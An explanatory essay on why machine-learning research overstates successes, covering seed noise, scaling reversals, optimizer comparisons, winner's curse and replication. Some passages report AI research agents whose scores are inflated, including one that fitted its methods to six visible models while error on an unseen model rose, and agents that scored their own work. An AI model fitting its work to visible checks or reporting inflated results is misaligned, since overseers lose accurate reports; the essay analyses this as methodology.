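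Results can also depend on choices that aren't usually considered tuning, such as batch size. In a separate benchmark, Andrei Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimizers Mars and AdEMAMix above Muon, whereas Wen's group ranked Muon above Mars. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov's most carefully tuned runs used at most 0.1 million tokens per step, and Wen's used at least 0.4 million. Mars and AdEMAMix average out noise in the gradients, which helps less when a large batch has already averaged over many examples. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) fits this explanation, since it reports that Muon's lead over AdamW grows with batch size. Each group seems to have picked batch sizes that suited its hardware, so the number of chips it had may have affected which optimizer came out ahead.

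### Savings that vanish on the chip

A method that saves arithmetic can still run slower if the chip spends longer moving data, which is probably what happened to the Evolved Transformer in the 2021 re-test. The Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly, is a more extreme case. Tay and colleagues' large version needed 20% fewer operations than the ordinary large Transformer but completed 1.6 training steps per second against 3.6. For the large Performer, the operation count understated the gain in speed, since it ran 22% faster with only 4% fewer operations. However, its loss was 2.16, against 1.61 for the ordinary large Transformer. Even the ordinary small Transformer, with a twelfth of the parameters and five times the speed, did better at 2.02.

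FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, computes attention without storing the full table of scores. For a text of 8,192 tokens, that table holds 67 million scores for each attention head (one of several sets of comparisons that run side by side). A straightforward program writes the table to the chip's main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, and then writes and reads the weights too. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's fast internal memory, and keeps running totals so that the weights come out the same apart from rounding.

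Substitutes for standard attention, such as the Performer, changed the mathematics to save arithmetic, which made models less accurate. FlashAttention, one of the most useful ideas of its period, kept the mathematics and reduced memory traffic, so it didn't reduce accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues list it among the advances that cut training time and energy without changing the operation count, so a measure based on that count would show no improvement.

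Muon has the reverse problem: it learns more from each step, but each step takes longer. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared it with AdamW on two small language models and two image classifiers. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons on equal data, but AdamW did better on the language models given equal training time. Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time in the standard code. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found something similar with much larger diffusion models, which generate content by removing noise and ranged from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon improved the best quality score by 13% to 19%, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses sooner at every size.

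These failures may not be permanent. An optimizer runs once per step regardless of how many tokens the step contains, so its share of the training time falls as batches grow. Wen and colleagues also cite evidence that good code can keep the extra time such methods take below 10%. If Muon needs 1.3 times fewer steps and each step takes 10% longer, training is still 1.18 times as fast. If each step takes twice as long, training is about a third slower.

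### When a lead shrinks with scale

No laboratory can test every idea on its largest model. Teams train small models of several sizes, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the loss at full size. The usual curve is a power law,

loss = E + A × C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation, E is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, A sets the height of the curve and α, the exponent, sets how fast the loss falls. If a researcher subtracts E and plots the rest against computation on logarithmic scales, the points should lie on a straight line that she can extend to larger models.

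Two such lines cross if their slopes differ, since the steeper one must eventually fall below the other. In the invented example below, C is the amount of computation, in multiples of what the smallest test used. The baseline follows 2 + 1.50 × C^(−0.100), and a new idea follows 2 + 1.44 × C^(−0.095). The last column shows the computation the baseline would need to match the new idea, divided by the computation the new idea used.

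| Computation | Baseline loss | New idea's loss | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.500 | 3.440 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 3.191 | 3.157 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 2.946 | 2.930 | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | 2.752 | 2.747 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 2.597 | 2.600 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 2.474 | 2.482 | 0.85 |

The new idea starts with a 1.5-fold speedup and does better in the first four comparisons, but the curves cross at about 3,500 units, and at full size it wastes computation. A team that tested it only at the first size would be enthusiastic, but testing at three sizes would show the speedup shrinking and give the team reason to worry.

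Estimating where the curves cross is much harder. If the new idea's exponent were 0.097 instead of 0.095, the curves would cross at about 800,000 units, and the idea would be worth using in the full-sized model. If the exponent were 0.093, they would cross at about 340 units. With one run at each of the first three sizes and a seed noise of 0.005 in the loss, the typical error in the difference between the two exponents is about 0.002, which is enough to produce either result.

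Douglas described the same difficulty at Google. He told Patel that a team works from a series of points and a trend line but never knows whether the trend will hold, and that "things which can help at smaller scales can actually hurt at larger scales". When Patel remarked that there must be many runs that went flat behind every smooth curve in a published report, Douglas agreed that there were many other lines, going in different directions. He gave no examples or counts, so his account confirms that such reversals happen in a leading laboratory but not how often.

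A design's advantage can shrink as models get larger, for several reasons. The design may build in something, such as the importance of neighbouring words, that a small model can't learn but a large model learns from its data anyway. Settings that suit a small model may be wrong for a large one. Greater depth can also turn a mild instability into a collapse, which is probably what happened to HybridNorm at 3 billion parameters.

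### Ten architectures at different sizes

Tay and colleagues at Google and DeepMind made the first broad study of how Transformer-like designs improve with size. They trained over 100 models with ten architectures, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, in one codebase. The ordinary Transformer improved most steadily with size, although it was often not the best at a given size.

The Evolved Transformer lost its lead as the models grew:

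| Size | Transformer loss | Evolved loss | Transformer SuperGLUE | Evolved SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The compared models don't match exactly in size. The tiny Evolved Transformer had 19% more parameters than the model it was compared with, which may explain its narrow lead. The largest had 24% fewer, although it used 12% more operations. The scores are also noisy. On SuperGLUE, a Transformer with gated activation functions scored 4 points below the ordinary one at the large size and 1.4 points above it at the largest. Scale is unlikely to explain that change. The Evolved Transformer's reversal is believable mainly because both measures agree at the three largest sizes.

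ALBERT saves memory by using the same parameters in every layer. From the small to the large version, its loss improved from 2.36 to 2.20, but its SuperGLUE score fell from 62.0 to 54.1. A team that extrapolated only the loss would have expected the larger model to be better. The version tested also shared parameters between the two halves of the network, which may have contributed to the decline.

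Tay and colleagues trained all the architectures with one recipe, which closely followed an established recipe for the ordinary Transformer. Some of the Transformer's advantage at large sizes may therefore come from settings that suited it better. The study also poorly predicted how useful mixtures of experts would be at scale. Loss fell less steeply with computation for the Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, than for the ordinary Transformer (a slope of 0.23 against 0.54), yet mixtures of experts were later used in very large models such as DeepSeek-V3. Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled up their largest Switch model badly, and that single poor result probably flattened the slope.

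### The disputed lead of new optimizers

The best recent evidence on shrinking gains comes from optimizers, because several groups have tested the same few ideas on models of different sizes. Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They varied the amount of training text from about 20 tokens per parameter, a common standard for efficient training, to eight times that. They calculated each optimizer's speedup from the amount of text AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss, so a speedup of 1.3 means AdamW needed 1.3 times as much text.

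Published claims for new optimizers had mostly been speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. Against the well-tuned AdamW baseline, no speedup exceeded 1.4 times, and the best fell from 1.3 or 1.4 on the smallest models to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, downstream evaluations no longer showed a benefit. After training on 193 billion tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.2% on ten tasks and the Muon model 67.0%. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

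Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that this loss of benefit at scale comes from poorly chosen settings rather than from the idea itself. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, then calculated the settings for larger models. Their learning rate rule keeps each update's effect on a layer's output about the same as layers get wider, and their weight decay rule makes weight decay inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a speedup of about 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion parameters. With a scaling rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup fell below 1.1 times at the largest size.

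Small errors in the settings can hide part of an improvement because loss changes slowly with computation. Qiu and colleagues point out that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in computation. Wen's group used fitted curves to choose settings at 1.2 billion parameters. A full search confirmed that the predicted settings were nearly ideal for AdamW, but the group reports no such search for Muon at that size. If Muon's predicted settings were even slightly worse, its lead would have looked too small.

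Wen's group's forecast for 7 billion parameters now looks doubtful when applied to this whole family of ideas. The sequel, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), tested a version of Muon that holds the overall size of each parameter matrix fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, this version kept a speedup of 20% to 30%, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. At 8 billion, its final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's. That comparison used hand-picked settings for both optimizers, and it doesn't directly refute the forecast for ordinary Muon because it tested a modified version. But a team that had dropped Muon because of the forecast would have missed an improvement that needed only a modest change to Muon.

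Muon's advantage may also reverse after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, pretrained models with each optimizer and then fine-tuned them. With enough pretraining text, the AdamW models performed better after fine-tuning, and larger models reached this point with fewer tokens per parameter. Developers fine-tune nearly every model they release, so this result could matter more to them than Muon's lower loss before fine-tuning. Together, these studies make it likely that Muon's real gain is well below the original twofold claims, but they leave unclear how the gain changes with model size.

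### The changes that grew with scale

Some ideas help more at larger scale, and they may account for most of the field's progress. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 let language models reach the same performance with 22,000 times less computation. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the known improvements on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

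They looked for the missing gains by training models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The main comparison was between the Transformer and the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The Transformer's loss fell faster with computation, with an exponent of 0.093 against 0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023 but well below the largest, puts that factor in the hundreds. The modern Transformer and one with parts from 2017 had almost the same exponent, so the many small improvements made since 2017 gave roughly the same benefit at every size.

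The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra computation into a larger model. In 2022 a DeepMind group found that the model and the text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla after the model they trained with it. Later researchers traced the OpenAI group's error partly to the small size of its experiments. By a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive from the Chinchilla results, the two rules give practically the same loss at 10^19 operations, so the error was easy to miss. At 1.3 × 10^22, the typical 2023 level, the older rule needs 3.7 times as much computation as the newer one to reach the same loss.

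Together these two changes account for a 1,309-fold gain out of an estimated 3,360-fold total. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, which puts the two changes at 88% of the total.

The total is uncertain because it comes from extending curves from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude in computation. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can put the total anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, even if the measured loss at 10^16 operations stays fixed. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have Transformers. The conclusion that a few changes contributed most is more reliable because it held in all these checks, but it covers only the improvements in the study and leaves out gains from better training data.

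If that conclusion is right, the number of successful ideas is a misleading measure of research progress. Most of the ideas that worked in the study improved efficiency by less than a factor of 1.5, while one architecture contributed more than all the rest combined. A lab with a low success rate could make more progress than one with a high rate if the gains from its few successes grow with scale.

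### Good ideas that small tests reject

In the example with two power laws, suppose instead that a team already uses the design that does better at small sizes, and someone proposes the other one. The proposal loses at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of computation and wins at 100,000. Any team that required a win on a small model would discard it.

The Transformer might have failed such a test if the models had been small enough. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted cross at roughly 10^13 operations, below which the LSTM would have the lower loss. This crossing is extrapolated, since the smallest amount of computation used for the fit was about a thousand times larger. The Chinchilla rule is a clearer example of an idea that would have looked useless, though not harmful, in small experiments.

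Smaller examples are easier to find. In *Tune the Baseline First*, the real share of a Muon refinement's advantage over an untuned baseline grew from 10% to 21% as the model became eight times larger. Large batches typically do worse than small ones early in training and overtake them later, according to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. The modified Muon in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* also starts slightly behind and pulls ahead only near the end, as the learning rate falls, so stopping the run early would wrongly make it look worse.

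There are fewer proven cases of an idea harming small models but helping large ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility but give no example, and the HyperConnections results described earlier compare different versions of the method, so they don't prove it either. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that such ideas are rare, because hardly anyone pays for a large run of an idea that has just failed in a small one. Groups without much computation can't look for such ideas.

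A team may still be right to filter ideas by testing them on small models. Suppose that 10 of its 100 ideas would help at full size. Seven of those pass the small tests, along with 15 ideas whose benefit will fade at scale, and the other 78 fail. Of the ideas that pass, 7 in 22 work, so the team needs about three large runs per success. Of those that fail, only 3 in 78 would work, which means 26 large runs per success. The filter is worth using even though it loses 30% of the good ideas, unless one of the lost ideas is as important as the Transformer.

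Testing each idea at three small model sizes and watching the trend would save some of the sound ideas that small tests reject. An idea that loses by 0.06, then 0.03, then 0.01 as the models grow deserves a larger test more than one that wins by the same shrinking amounts. A few large runs are still necessary. Douglas told Patel that a team that keeps making small models more efficient may drift away from the methods that scale, and that only regular training runs near the limit of its computing capacity will reveal the drift.

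## How chance and selection inflate the count of successes

When few ideas work, even a careful test can produce more false successes than true ones. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas, of which 20 (2%) work. If its test has 80% power, 16 of the 20 working ideas pass. If the test also has a 5% false-positive rate, 49 of the 980 useless ideas pass by luck. The laboratory counts 65 successes, but only 16 of them, about 25%, are real.

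An independent repeat removes most of the mistakes. If the laboratory tests the 65 winners again, about 13 of the 16 real ones pass a second time, along with two or three of the 49 false ones, so about 84% of the remaining successes are real. In general, if p is the fraction of ideas that work, w is the power and f is the false-positive rate,

share of successes that are real = p × w / (p × w + (1 − p) × f).

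Each independent test that an idea passes multiplies the odds that it works by w/f, which is 16 here. The odds are 1:49 before any test, 16:49 after one pass, and 256:49 after two.

| Ideas that work | Ideas that pass one test | Real share of those | Real share after a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% | 14% | 72% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 25% | 84% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% | 97% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 87% | 99% |

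A laboratory where 2% of ideas work would see 6.5% of them pass, only slightly more than one where 1% work. It could correct for luck by estimating the fraction that work as p = (observed rate − f) / (w − f), where f is the pass rate for useless ideas and w is the pass rate for working ones, but this estimate is very uncertain when successes are rare. If all 1,000 ideas were useless, about 50 would still pass, and such a count typically varies by seven or eight. Sixty-five successes are therefore consistent with anywhere from almost none to about 4% of the ideas working.

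Extra training runs help most if the laboratory also makes its test stricter. In the re-test by Zhao and colleagues, average accuracy varied by about 0.21 percentage points between seeds. With that much noise, and a 5% false-positive rate, comparing one run of the baseline with one of the new idea would detect a real gain of half a point only 52% of the time. Three runs of each would detect it 90% of the time. But if 2% of ideas work, the share of successes that are real would rise only from 18% to 27%, because 49 useless ideas per 1,000 tested would still pass. If the laboratory instead used the three runs to cut the false-positive rate to 0.5%, it would detect 64% of the good ideas, and 72% of its successes would be real.

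### Noise estimated from three runs

Those figures assume that the laboratory knows exactly how noisy its results are. Zhao and colleagues estimated the noise from three baseline runs, and whether HybridNorm passed depends on that estimate. HybridNorm's only run at 1.2 billion parameters scored 3.19 baseline standard deviations above the baseline's mean. If the estimate were exact, a useless change would score that far from the mean, in either direction, only 0.14% of the time. Multiplying by 19, the number of tests, gives 2.7%, so HybridNorm passed the correction for multiple tests.

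The calculation needs two adjustments. The baseline's mean comes from only three runs, so the gap between it and a new run varies by √(1 + 1/3), or 1.155, times as much as a single run does. That reduces 3.19 to 2.76. The standard deviation is uncertain too, since three runs have a 22% chance of giving less than half the true value. A t-test allows for this by treating large gaps as less surprising when the noise estimate comes from few runs. Its degrees of freedom are the number of runs behind the estimate minus one, which is two here. For two degrees of freedom,

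p-value = 1 − t / √(t² + 2) = 1 − 2.76 / √(2.76² + 2) ≈ 0.11.

A change with no effect would therefore show a gain or loss at least this large about 11% of the time, even before any correction for testing 19 methods, so HybridNorm's gain is at best weak evidence that it helps.

This doesn't show that HybridNorm is useless. With two degrees of freedom, a single run would have to beat the baseline by about 4.7 points, five times the largest gain at that model size, to pass the corrected test. A more generous calculation pools the noise from all nine runs of the baseline, QK-Norm and Softpick, assuming they are equally noisy. That gives HybridNorm a p-value of about 0.013, which still fails the corrected test once multiplied by 19. HybridNorm and three other apparent improvements were each run only once, and Zhao and colleagues say the eight more runs needed to test each three times were beyond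 their budget.

The evidence is stronger for Softpick, or rather for the function Zhao and colleagues tested under that name, because they ran it three times. Those runs scored 49.2%, 49.1% and 49.3%, while the best baseline run scored 48.5%. A t-test comparing the Softpick runs with the baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying that by 19 gives 0.10, so even Softpick narrowly misses the strict standard. Zhao and colleagues seem to have chosen it for extra runs because it had scored well, so the first score would normally be likely to overstate its performance. But the two later runs averaged almost exactly the same as the first.

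By the same t-test, a useless method would also have an 11% chance of passing that study's looser standard, two standard deviations above the baseline. The chance would be only 2.3% if the noise were known exactly. Six of the 19 methods passed, compared with about two expected if all were useless. Some of the six are probably real improvements, although all 19 comparisons used the same three baseline runs, so unrepresentative baseline runs could have let several useless methods pass together.

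### Noise that papers leave out

The error bar papers usually quote covers only the variation from the choice of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* puts this error bar at about ±3.4 points for a test of 1,000 questions, and reports that the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Anyone relying on the usual error bar would mistake many chance differences for real ones.

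Fixing only one source of randomness may remove little of the noise in training results. *Pre-training under infinite compute* gives a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 when both the initial parameters and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Either source alone seems to produce about 90% of the full variation, though each figure comes from only five runs.

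Scores also fluctuate within a run. In *Signal and Noise*, the last 30 saved copies of a billion-parameter model varied by 1.7 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. A researcher who reports the best copy can gain a point without improving anything. *Signal and Noise* also trained 20 more models and found that benchmarks that fluctuate most late in a run tend to vary most between seeds too, so a team can identify its noisiest benchmarks without training extra models.

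Even a finished model that chooses words partly at random gives different answers each time it runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models with 20 seeds each and found that scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. The original evaluations of such models had averaged scores over anywhere from one to 64 answers per question. Changing only the computing cluster moved one model's score by up to 8 points.

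One experiment can produce both a solid result and a doubtful one. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, average accuracy improved in all three seeds, but reproducing earlier text word for word improved in two and got worse in the third. A single seed could not have shown which gain was more reliable.

### Why the best result is usually a lucky one

When a team tests many ideas, the one with the highest score is usually luckier than average as well as better than average. Its score therefore overstates its true gain, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose that the true gains of a group of ideas have an average of m and a standard deviation of s, and that measurement noise has a standard deviation of e. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of an idea's true gain is

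m + (measured gain − m) × s² / (s² + e²).

The fraction at the end is the part of the measured spread that is real. If m is zero and s and e are both 0.3 points, the fraction is one half, so a measured gain of 0.8 points becomes an estimate of 0.4. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the noise in a comparison of two single runs was about 0.3 points.

If a team tests 20 such ideas, each against its own baseline run, the idea with the largest measured gain will show 0.79 points on average, but its true gain will average only 0.40. With 100 ideas, those averages rise to 1.06 and 0.53, so the winner is better but its gain is overstated by more. If the team tests 20 ideas with three runs of each idea and three of its baseline, the winner's average measured gain falls to 0.65 points, but its true gain rises to 0.49 because less noise helps the team pick a better idea.

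The correction is larger when the average idea does harm. If m is −0.3 points, a measured gain of 0.5 points becomes an estimated gain of 0.1.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested a version of this formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. The first rewrite often helped, because the starting instruction was only one sentence long. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task. When the program used 16 questions to pick the winner, the winner's real advantage over the average of its round was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage. The formula's predictions of this share were off by about 6 percentage points on average.

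The winning code's score may also be partly luck. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, compared programs that had won a selection with fresh programs written for the same ideas, on 31 tasks that involve classifying rows of a table. The selected programs scored about 0.4 points higher. The evidence is thin, since in one analysis restricted to programs that followed the idea faithfully, removing a single task cut the difference from 0.33 points to 0.01. The study's cost model still has a useful implication. A team judging an idea should write another independent implementation before running a second seed of the first, unless an implementation costs about ten times as much as a run.

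### Hundreds of looks at one validation set

An automated search makes this kind of selection hundreds of times. Suppose an agent tries 700 changes that have no effect, and keeps a change whenever its score beats the best so far. The first change has a one in two chance of beating the baseline, the second has a one in three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. Adding 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 gives about six, so the agent would keep about six useless changes on average and log each as an improvement. In the two-day autoresearch run, the changes together also improved a larger model, so chance can't explain the whole result, though it could explain a few of the kept changes.

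A model can score well by luck, either because of its training seed or because it happens to suit the validation text. Testing it on fresh text would show whether that model is better than the baseline, but the team would need to train with new seeds to learn whether the recipe is better. Crediting the idea requires both tests, because a model with a lucky seed may outperform the baseline on any text while the next model trained with the same recipe does not.

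In an extreme case from *cua-speedrun* (2026), an AI agent looked for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on only 32 of them. The agent could check each method against the results of six models. Over 34 candidate methods, the error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One extra model is a small test, but the agent had clearly fitted its methods to the six models it could check.

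Scores are inflated much more when the validation set is small. When Hu and Tang let their programs reuse the same 16 questions for up to 20 rounds, the final scores were 13 to 20 points too high, compared with 1 to 5 points too high with 256 questions. In one experiment that began with an already good instruction, the 16-question searches appeared to gain 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but performance actually fell by 2.2 points on one and did not change on the other.

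Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the search had never used, which took about a tenth as many evaluations as the search itself. This check removed the average bias, although a typical estimate was still off by 5.7 points. Stricter rules for accepting changes didn't lead to better final instructions, possibly because a version with a lucky score is already hard to beat, which makes a simple rule stricter than it looks. A loose rule may therefore be good enough for finding a better system, even though it makes the count of successful changes unreliable.

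Long searches don't always overfit, however. Earlier work had found that agents entering machine learning competitions got worse during long searches, and attributed this to overfitting to the validation data. Those agents chose their own data splits and reported their own scores. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) fixed the splits, hid the answers and scored every program separately. With these controls, the agents' average rank against human competitors rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. Without them, it stayed at about the 56th or 57th.

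Choosing the final program on untouched data made little further difference, so the main problem had been inconsistent scoring, not memorized validation data. This fits Hu and Tang's results if the competition data were large enough to reuse with little harm. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that longer searches could still make overfitting a problem.

Re-testing on new seeds doesn't always lower a winner's score. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) re-tested the finalists from two searches for reward formulas used to train agents. On ten fresh seeds, all three finalists from a method that concentrates on promising candidates scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower, while all three from a random search scored 0.02 to 0.11 higher. The winner's curse can explain the drops but not the gains, which may have occurred because the new seeds were easier for some formulas.

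Some automated research systems now include such checks, but their strictness varies. *AutoScientists* (2026) accepts a gain at once if it exceeds two standard deviations of the noise. A smaller gain needs a second run that also beats the current best. If luck has not inflated the current best score, a useless change has a one in four chance of beating it twice, so this rule still accepts many useless changes. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that re-runs the top candidates on fresh seeds, requires the gain to exceed the noise by a set margin, and then removes the changes one at a time to find which ones matter.

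### Selection in the literature

Published results pass through another round of selection, because failures are less likely to appear in print. Suppose 20 groups independently test the same useless idea with a 5% false-positive rate. There is a 64% chance that at least one gets a positive result. If one group does and is the only one to publish, the literature will contain one success and no failures, even though every group was honest and competent.

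Unequal tuning has a similar effect. If a researcher tries ten settings for her new method and runs the baseline once, there is a 10 in 11 chance that at least one setting beats the baseline, even if neither the method nor the settings make any difference. Her advantage is even larger if the settings do matter. This helps explain how the proposed method could rank first in 68 of the 69 SMOTE studies.

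Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that papers often credited new architectures with gains that came from better tuning. Their main example was a 2018 study by Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom, who tuned several language-model designs equally carefully. The ordinary LSTM, which had hardly changed since 1997, performed best, so several years of published improvements had come mostly from better tuning.

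Lipton and Steinhardt put part of the blame on reviewers, who reward technical novelty. A paper that introduces three changes looks more substantial than one with a single change, even if only one of the three helps. Unless the researchers remove each change in turn, readers will count three successes instead of one. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers prefer a paper that reports one simple idea that works and two that failed over a paper that combines all three ideas and gets the same improvement.

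### How far replication corrects the record

People often reply that none of this matters for long, because other researchers will drop the methods that don't work and keep those that do. There is good evidence for this. Gated activation functions and RMS normalization, which met the strictest standard in the 2021 re-test, were part of the standard recipe that Zhao and colleagues used as their baseline five years later. The arithmetic also supports it, since 99% of the ideas that pass three independent tests in the opening example actually work.

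Some researchers argue that demanding cleaner papers would slow the field down. Early readers of *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* compared research to training a neural network, where many quick, noisy steps usually get further than a few exact ones. Lipton and Steinhardt took the point seriously, but replied that better checks often need only a few extra days of experiments. They also agreed that the field corrects itself, and said this happens because people keep arguing about standards.

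False successes can take years to correct. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a 2009 review of search engine research that covered results since 1998. Many papers had compared their methods with the same weak baselines, and the reported improvements never added up to a meaningful gain. Tests by different groups aren't independent if they share a weak baseline or a faulty library, and a method that nobody tries again is still counted as a success.

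Wide adoption is also better evidence for a whole recipe than for each part of it. The 2012 paper that made deep networks a leading approach to image recognition introduced several techniques together, and researchers later found that some of them were unnecessary. The system was a breakthrough, but anyone who counted each technique as a success would have counted too many. Other groups may keep an unnecessary part for years because removing it means retesting a recipe that already works.

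Replication also can't recover good ideas that fail a test by bad luck. If each test has 80% power, only about 10 of the 20 working ideas in the opening example would pass three in a row. The methods that survive are reliable successes, but counting only them underestimates how many of the original ideas would have worked.

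## Whether anyone can pick the working ideas in advance

Skill at choosing ideas before testing them is called research taste. One way to measure it is to divide the success rate of the chosen ideas by the success rate of all the candidates. Suppose a researcher lists 100 ideas, of which 10 would work, and picks 20 to test. If 5 of the 20 work, her success rate is 25%, compared with 10% for the full list, so her taste multiplies it by 2.5. Someone choosing at random would average a multiplier of 1.

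A researcher who picks half of the available ideas can at most double the success rate, however good her judgement. The limit is higher if she is more selective. Measuring how much her choices improve the success rate requires testing some of the ideas she rejected, which laboratories rarely do. Without those tests, a high success rate may mean that she has excellent taste or that most ideas in her area work.

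### Good rankings and bad probabilities

A judge can rank ideas correctly and still be badly wrong about how likely each one is to work. In this invented example, Ann and Ben both estimate the chance that each of five ideas will beat the baseline.

| Idea | Actual change in accuracy (points) | Ann's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | −0.1 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | −0.2 | 70% | 20% |
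| 4 | −0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | −0.9 | 50% | 20% |

Ann ranks all five ideas in the right order, but her estimates imply 3.5 successes and only one idea works. Ben can't tell the ideas apart, but his estimates are calibrated: ideas he rates at 20% work 20% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Ann scores 0.35 and Ben scores 0.16, while saying 50% every time would score 0.25.

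Ann can help a team choose which idea to try if it can run only one test. Her probabilities are not a reliable guide to whether any of the five ideas deserves an expensive training run, because they would justify running all five.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Three Stanford researchers ran an early large test of how well experts judge ideas on paper. Reviewers compared research ideas from human experts with ideas from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which. All the ideas were for new prompting methods, which change the instructions given to a language model instead of retraining it. The reviewers rated the AI ideas significantly more novel.

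In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each participant chose preferred topics, received a random idea, worked on it for about 100 hours, and wrote a short paper. Participants could change details such as the datasets but not the central method. A new group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the results. All scores are out of 10.

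| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas went from clearly ahead to slightly behind, although the final differences could be due to chance when each idea counts once. Both groups did poorly in absolute terms. On the reviewers' effectiveness scale, the average idea of either kind scored between 3 (mostly on par with existing methods) and 5 (mixed results with small gains). These averages don't show how many ideas beat their baselines.

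Scores fell partly because reviewers had often assumed, before any experiments, that an idea would work. One wrote that an idea's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Six AI ideas also lost an attractive feature when participants replaced the proposed evaluations by human judges with automatic ones to save time and money. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

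The AI ideas may also have suffered from the winner's curse. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. This kind of filter favours proposals that sound good, whether or not they work. The human ideas were not selected through such a large automated tournament, so the effect would have been smaller for them.

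Within each group, the early scores predicted the later ones poorly. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ideas. For excitement it was −0.32 among the AI ideas, so the ones that excited reviewers most at first tended to get lower excitement scores later. These correlations are imprecise because there were so few ideas. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.54. The reviewers may have had some ability to predict which ideas would work, but the study found little evidence of it.

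### Experts against a trained model

A simpler task is to say which of two ideas will do better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, set this task to both language models and human experts. (This is a different Wen from the one who compared optimizers.)

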